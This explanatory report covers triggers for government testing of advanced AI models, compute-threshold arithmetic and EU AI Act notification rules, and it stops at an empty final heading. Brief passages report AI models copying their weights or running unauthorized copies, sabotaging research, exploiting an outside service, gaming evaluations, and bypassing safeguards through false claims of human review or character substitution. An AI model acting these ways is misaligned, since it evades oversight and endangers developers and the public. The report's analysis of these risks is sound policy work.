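# Training checkpoints and capability milestones as triggers for government testing of AI models

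## Why government testing is tied to product launch, and what that misses

Governments that test advanced AI models mostly do so shortly before launch, when a developer makes a model available to people outside the company. Launch is then the trigger, meaning the event in a model's development that sets off a legal or agreed duty, such as notifying a regulator or giving government testers access. Launch goes by several names in laws and agreements, including deployment, release and placing on the market. "Deployment" is the most confusing, because some writers also use it for a company's use of its own model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on that practice, found that in most cases the word could cover more than a public or commercial release.

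A launch trigger works well if the model is launched and the danger begins only then, but neither is certain. A testing requirement could instead take effect once training has used a set amount of computing power or reached a certain point, when the model shows a measured ability, when the company first uses it internally, or on a fixed date. Choosing among these requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

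### From a planned run to a launched model

A developer first decides how large to make the model, what data to train it on, and how many chips to use and for how long. These choices give an estimate of the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training will use. Staff then collect and clean the data.

Pre-training, the largest single run, comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. They can load and test it while the main run continues, and go back to it if something breaks.

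The base model that comes out of pre-training contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it usable through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and their own tests until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A test of the base model alone can therefore miss much of what the finished model will do.

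Developers then build the model into a system, adding an interface, content filters and software that lets it use tools. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, stresses that one model can be used in many systems with quite different risks.

A model's first users are often its developer's own staff. Internal use means use of a model by its developer's staff or systems, including to build other models, whether or not the company ever launches it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how models used internally differ from those customers get. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had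 said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

These stages overlap, because staff may use a model that is still in training, and training continues after launch. But each stage gives a government a different opportunity to test the model.

| Moment | What exists by then | What a government could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of training compute, but no model | Notice that a large run is coming |
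| Pre-training | Checkpoints of growing ability | Notice that compute has passed a set quantity; access to a checkpoint |
| Post-training | Successive versions and the developer's own test results | A report that the model has reached a stated ability; access for testers |
| Internal use | A working model, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions | Notice of first use; a risk assessment; tests in the setting where staff use it |
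| Launch | A finished model with its public safeguards | Tests before outsiders get access |
| After launch | A model that changes with updates | Incident reports; repeat tests |

### Why launch became the usual moment

A launch is easy to see because the company announces it, customers use the product, and researchers and journalists examine it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals.

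The model is also nearly finished just before launch, so testers examine something close to what the public will get, and the results don't go out of date quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers run risk evaluations to decide whether to release a model, so a government test fits into a decision the company is already making. Launch is when the public, including some malicious users, first gets access to the model, so testing just before then is sensible for a danger such as a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack.

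Tying government testing to product launch is a habit carried over from the regulation of ordinary products. Kwon and Casper trace it to three assumptions: that development and use happen at separate times, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions hold fairly well for ordinary products such as toasters.

US testing agreements are also tied to product launch. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", which presupposes a public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)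 in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models.

The version of a model that testers receive matters as much as when they receive it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than how it usually behaves. A refusal to write an attack program may mean that the model is unable to write one, or only that it has learned to decline. Testers therefore need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes elicitation much easier. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies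 may take part.

The work has led Anthropic to fix two weaknesses in its models' safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that earlier tests found a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters.

But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI, the center behind them, has no permanent legal standing. CNN put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million. Days after CAISI announced the May agreements, its staff received an order to take the page down, with no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to press accounts summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.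 By October the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a further review before release, but this too leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

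Britain started earlier, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has built up its testing team since November 2023. The institute traces its pre-launch testing to an agreement at that month's Bletchley Park summit. According to CNN, it had three times as many staff as CAISI. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give the institute recent core models before launch, though no law requires them to. The institute publishes only some of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

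This access depends on goodwill, and the developer's alone may not be enough. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed itself in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### What a test at launch comes too late for

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. An AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to machines the company does not control. It might do so while still in training, and tests scheduled for launch would not catch it.

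Part of that argument now has a real example. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test had left one of its models connected to the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service, as eWeek reports. No customer was involved. Two months later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance for such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies or security. The guidance expressly covers development and evaluation.

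Even a good test at launch examines the product sold to customers, not the model as the company uses it internally. Testers may learn that the model can find flaws in software. But whether it can reach the company's training cluster, and whether anyone would notice, depends on permissions it has only inside the company.

A model can also be stolen before launch, since its weights are a file and a thief can copy a checkpoint months before the product exists. The public safeguards then offer little protection, because the thief controls the model and can try to train them away. A government test could show how dangerous a stolen model would be, and so how well the company should guard it, although the test would not itself stop a theft. The results would help only if they came while there was still time to improve security. METR compares this to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where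 strict security begins long before anything goes into use.

Testing just before launch can also find a danger late or miss it entirely. By the last weeks, the company has spent most of the money and probably fixed a date, so this is the most expensive time to act on a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before launch do not reliably predict risk in real use. It also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If testers examine a model only once, at the end, they have no earlier results to compare with a suspicious one.

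A launch trigger can also miss the models that look most dangerous, because developers have the strongest reasons not to launch them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. UK AISI still tested the model and published findings six days after the announcement. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. That access depended on Anthropic's willingness to share the model.

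Some developers may not launch a product for years. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with the stated aim of making safe superintelligence its first and only product. A rule that tied testing to launch would not require testing of its models in the meantime, however capable they became. The company is also not among the five developers with publicly announced CAISI agreements as of May 2026.

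For most developers today, tying testing to launch probably only delays it, because companies need revenue and release nearly every important model eventually. That delay is a serious problem if companies use their best models to build the next ones, because the most consequential work then happens before the government tests the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. There is also no technical reason to wait for launch. In 2026, METR embedded a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out how a hostile model might run unauthorized copies of itself there, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

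### Notification and testing are different duties

Proposals for earlier oversight often conflate two duties that a government might impose on developers, notification and testing. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell the authorities when, for example, a training run passes a certain size, staff begin using a new model, or an incident occurs. This can involve little more than filling in a form. Under a duty to be tested, the developer must let someone else examine the model, which takes access, secure facilities, skilled testers and weeks of work on both sides.

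In practice, notifying the government is easily confused with giving testers access. According to The Straits Times, a White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, but this requirement does not give testers access. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the underlying evaluation data stays with the company, so officials who read a summary see only the company's assessment of its own model.

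Notification is still worth having, because testing depends on it. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, data and weights. But to use that power on a model used only inside a company, regulators would already need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. An early notice that requires little effort from the company can give regulators that starting point, even if it reveals almost nothing about what the model can do. Neither a notification duty nor a testing duty, by itself, gives a government the power to stop anything.

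### Five questions to ask of any trigger

1. **What sets it off?** The developer and the regulator should be able to agree on whether the event has happened. Launch does fairly well here, although access for a few chosen partners, as opposed to the public, is already a borderline case.
2. **Who can observe it?** Everyone sees a launch. Only the developer sees a checkpoint or a test score, so a trigger built on either needs honest reporting or some way to check.
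3. **How early does it come?** The useful measure is the time left to act before the harm in question. Launch comes before misuse by customers, and after any theft or accident during training.
4. **What duty follows?** It may be a notice, a written assessment, access for testers or a pause until they finish. Under the CAISI and UK AISI agreements, testing before launch is a promise that the developer chose to make.
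5. **What does the government learn?** A compute figure shows that a model may be powerful. A capability evaluation shows some of what it can do, if the elicitation was good. To learn what a model could do with the permissions it has inside the company, testers have to look there.

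## Compute thresholds: counting training compute and finding when the line is crossed

The earliest point at which a government could attach a duty is when a developer plans a training run. The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it, but the developer already knows roughly how much computation the run will take. Under a compute threshold, a legal presumption or duty applies if training compute exceeds a set amount. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which the EU AI Act uses, and 10^26, which appears in several American laws and bills. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication.

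### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can work from the chips or from the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute. N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, and H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. Utilization falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

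The second formula needs no knowledge of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission's example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

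This shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For those, P should be the number of parameters active for each token. If one parameter in eight is active, using the full count overstates the compute eightfold.

The two methods should roughly agree, so anyone checking a developer's figure can compare their results. Both are hard for outsiders to apply, though. Leading developers often keep parameter and token counts secret. Chip counts leak more easily, but the same chip runs about twice as fast or more with less precise numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. Someone who knows the chips but guesses the precision wrong could easily be off by a factor of two. The developer has all of these numbers,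 and the EU asks only for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

### What belongs in the total

There is no agreed standard for which computing to count, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Leaving out later training mattered little while it used comparatively little computing. The EU instead uses a cumulative count, and as a general rule developers should include all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. The European Commission draws the boundary as follows.

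| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the model's weights, including fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The training behind any existing weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
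| | Training a separate model that scores this one's outputs |
| | Safety evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |

The weight updates in reinforcement learning plainly count as training compute. The model's attempts at each task probably count too, including the failed ones, since the European Commission would count all 100 samples if a developer generated 100 and trained on the best ten. A rule that counts only pre-training would exclude all of this. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be above 10^26 if both count, but below it if only pre-training does.

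Excluding a parent model's training compute is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and much of the large model's ability carries over. Suppose the parent has 10^12 parameters and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of private training data with it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total includes that amount, which is less than 1% of the parent's training compute. Leaving out the parent's training compute understates what it took to produce the small model's abilities. The exclusion does have a practical reason, because without it every small model distilled from a large one would count as large.

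A model's compute total can also keep growing after launch, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and receives 1.5 × 10^24 with each major update passes 10^25 at the second update, perhaps a year or more after customers first used it.

### A worked run

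For a dense model with 10^12 parameters trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens, the second formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day run at a steady rate adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Total so far | Time since the start | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 48 minutes | 17 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days | 1.7 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 17 trillion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 50 trillion |

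The first row is the European Commission's rough mark for calling a model general-purpose at all, and this run passes it within the hour.

By the hardware formula, reaching 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 87,000 chips, if each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and runs at 40% utilization. The calculation divides 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days and by each chip's effective speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A developer has to plan before assembling that many chips, and the plan already sets the total compute and the approximate date on which the run will cross each threshold. The European Commission accordingly tells developers to estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run begins.

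The forecast does not need to be very accurate for a run this large. If the true total turned out 30% lower, at 2.1 × 10^26, the run would still pass both lines, on about day 5 and day 48 instead of day 3 and day 33. Forecasting is harder when the planned total is close to a line. A run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take 30%, could end on either side of 10^26, and the result may depend on how much reinforcement learning the developer decides to add months later. Such runs need to be monitored for the crossing as training goes on.

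A duty that began only when a run passed the threshold would often come too late to be of much use. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing and AI models, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025. At the utilization assumed above, one million of them on a single run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about three days. Real runs are slower because a company divides its chips among many jobs. Runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects the longest to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than nine months would stop making economic sense. But as companies add chips, any useful warning has to be based on the developer's plan for the run.

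### Why compute is an attractive trigger

Compute has an advantage over any test of a model because a government can know the figure before there is a model to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes other advantages. Compute is a number that can be compared across different chips and software, so developers and regulators have less to argue about than they would over a test result. It is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which creates records of compute use, although someone still has to check what developers report.

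Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. The article cites Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator who wanted to find every large training run would therefore have few companies to check.

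That last advantage weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the chips for a given training run cost less than a third as much after three years.

### Better algorithms move the line

The more serious problem is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding training methods that get the same result with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these gains are equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 16 in three years. A model that once took 10^25 FLOP would then take about 6 × 10^23, and would fall below a threshold still set at 10^25.

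One proposed remedy is to count effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set the line at 10^25 FLOP "in 2023 terms", and a run in 2026 would then reach it with far fewer actual operations. The rate of adjustment is hard to agree on because it depends on which ability one measures and on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect of size with invented numbers: a new design saves 10% of the compute on a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. No single index would be right for both, and developers would have a reason to argue for whichever gave them the lower total. A simpler remedy is to let a regulator revise the threshold, as the EU does, though this only works if the regulator keeps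 up with better algorithms.

Leading developers have begun discussing loss as another measure. Loss is the error a model makes when predicting text. It falls as the model improves, whether the improvement came from more compute or a better algorithm, so it reflects algorithmic progress better than a compute count does. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss after pre-training and proposed that developers set common limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, good enough to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He also points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to solve science problems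 and write code.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

A cumulative count includes reinforcement learning, but it treats every operation as equally valuable, even though some improve a model more than others. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can help as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 30, with far less extra work. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how their developers used the last few percent.

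Inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs, is a bigger gap. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Both raise performance without adding to the training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that they attach no duty to inference. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but inference compute can clearly substitute for some training compute.

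Ansari also summarizes earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could deliberately stay below a compute threshold. The developer could fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a small model into a larger one, or train less and use more compute for inference. The EU's cumulative count would catch much of the first three methods, since it includes the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, but it would not catch a shift from training to inference.

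Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory with many chips and no customers could use all its chips to run its best model on its own research without adding to its training compute total.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below that threshold but cannot confidently rule out. The 33 come from about a dozen developers, including Chinese companies, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number is now certainly higher. Epoch counts a model and its later variants once, and its list excludes models that are unknown outside the company that built them.

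Only two models on that list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure marked as speculative. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

Most of these numbers are rough estimates by outsiders. Even the compute figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. If both estimates were three times too high, Grok-3 would still be above 10^26, but Claude Opus 4 would fall below it.

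Forecasts were for many more models by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projected about 10 by 2027 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

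In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted the company as adding that many used "considerably less", and cited a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. He also quoted an Anthropic employee's remark that the models below 10^26 FLOP include some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities".

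If that is right, a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's models in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world when they came out. The lower threshold probably caught many of them, although their training compute is described only as "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

### How well compute still predicts ability

When a developer does not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was nearly exact, while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the actual compute.

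An average error of a factor of about two is small when models differ in compute by factors of thousands, so training compute is still closely related to ability among models built with similar methods. But the researchers had to leave older, less efficient models out of the comparison. They also did not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship might be different for them. All the leading models are now reasoning models.

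Results since then suggest that the relationship did change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which does not by itself explain why reasoning models improve faster.

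Grok 4 is the clearest single case. It had the largest known training run and scored 147.4 on the index in July 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later, according to Epoch AI. That gap is small, equal to about two months of progress at 14 points a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller models that assessments found about as good as Grok 4, and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' better algorithms. The very large run produced a model close to the best in the world, but several models that used less compute did as well or better.

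Training compute is less directly related to danger than to general ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a specialized tool for designing drug molecules. When its users set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. Such tools can need so little compute that any general threshold would miss them. To address this, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold creates a dispute over how much of a model's data has to be biological.

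Specific abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right about the underlying trend, but that matters less to a regulator, because an attack on a power grid also either works or fails, and regulators can't tell from the compute total when a model will become capable of one.

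### Does calling it a first filter answer the objections?

Few defenders of compute thresholds dispute these weaknesses. They usually reply that a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that the results should determine what happens next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes this position, and Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want officials to be able to change the number and replace the measure itself.

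The reply works well for harmless models that land above the line. Grok 4's developer would have faced some paperwork and perhaps some testing, and little would have been lost if the testers had found little to worry about. The EU allows for such models by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

A compute line works much less well as a first screen for dangerous models below it, because they are never passed on for further examination. The line therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly every model that matters. Suppose a government wants to examine every model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP and no later improvements. If those improvements are equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training compute, the line has to be between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms also improve at the rate given above, the line has to halve every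 nine months. The 10^25 line is within that range today, but 10^26 is already too high for this purpose.

A low threshold creates a different problem because it covers so many models. CAISI, with a staff of about 30, could not properly examine a few hundred. This weakens the filter argument only if every model above the threshold gets a full test. An official can read a notice in about an hour, and a government that received 300 notices could choose the dozen models most worth testing. So a low threshold makes sense for notification, as long as officials use some better measure to choose which models to test.

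A government can also have a separate way to cover models that fall below the compute threshold. The EU, for example, can designate a model based on its abilities, whatever its compute. This helps when a small model turns out to be dangerous after launch, since outsiders can then see what it does, but it helps much less when officials do not know about the model.

Another option is to define the models of interest by comparison. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition stays current as models improve and covers models however efficiently they were trained. But regulators can apply it only after a model exists and someone has measured it, so it loses the early warning that made compute thresholds attractive.

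A government could also count compute by company instead of by model. Developers now spend heavily on experiments, as Transformer reports, and the EU leaves exploratory research out of a model's total. A laboratory could therefore use an enormous amount of compute in a year without any single model crossing a threshold. A threshold on a company's total research compute would count those experiments, along with the inference its own agents use while doing research. Such figures already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own numbers. Officials couldn't learn about any particular model from a company total, but they could use it to decide which laboratories to ask for more information.

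## The EU duty to notify when a model will reach the compute threshold

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP. This duty applies even if the model does not exist yet, so the Commission can hear of a large training run before it starts.

The duty belongs to the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Every company that launches such a model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to the most advanced models, which are called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists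 chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises all of these rules.

### How the presumption becomes a deadline

Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Article presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities, unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can change that threshold or add benchmarks without a full revision of the Act.

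Article 52 requires a model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says providers can know this early because they allocate the compute in advance.

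Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. For example, a company might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decide six weeks in to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would take the total above the threshold. It would then have two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission, even if the extra training is months away.

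A developer may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that a model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, even if it is not certain. With the permitted 30% error, a run planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end above the threshold, and a cautious developer would probably notify, since doing so takes little effort.

On a literal reading, Article 52 would also require notice of a model that matched the world's best with less than 10^25 FLOP, because such a model also has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's narrower reading, only compute can trigger the duty until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, so a model below the threshold requires no notice, however capable it is.

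If a company further trains another company's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of the resulting model and must notify the Commission. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

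### What the notice contains, and how a company can contest it

The notice can be very short. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The developer files the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform for confidential documents. The Commission does not ask for test results, a safety plan or a copy of the model at this stage.

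A provider can argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it then has to disclose much more. It should include the model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises giving the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount and treatment of the training data, and the tools the model will use. The Commission may therefore learn more about a fairly weak model whose provider claims an exception than about a powerful one whose provider only notifies.

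The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Planned safeguards do not count, because a dangerous model with good safeguards is still in the class. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the heavier duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse an acceptance that relied on misleading information.

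Models only slightly above the compute threshold are probably the best candidates for an exception. The European Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, and the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about one-fortieth of the compute of the largest known training run, so its developer could reasonably argue that it was far behind the frontier. The Commission can therefore exempt some harmless models above the threshold without raising it for everyone.

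### Models that the Commission designates itself

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The provider's heavier duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

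The panel can issue an alert by a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if its provider failed to notify. The duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €500 million or less, including one with no sales, would therefore owe at most €15 million, a small part of what a leading training run costs.

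But the European Commission first has to find out about the model. An employee could report a missing notice through the whistleblower tool the Commission launched in 2026, and a business that builds on the model can complain through a separate channel. While the model is still in training, an employee is the more likely source because no business is using it yet.

### The steps for one planned run

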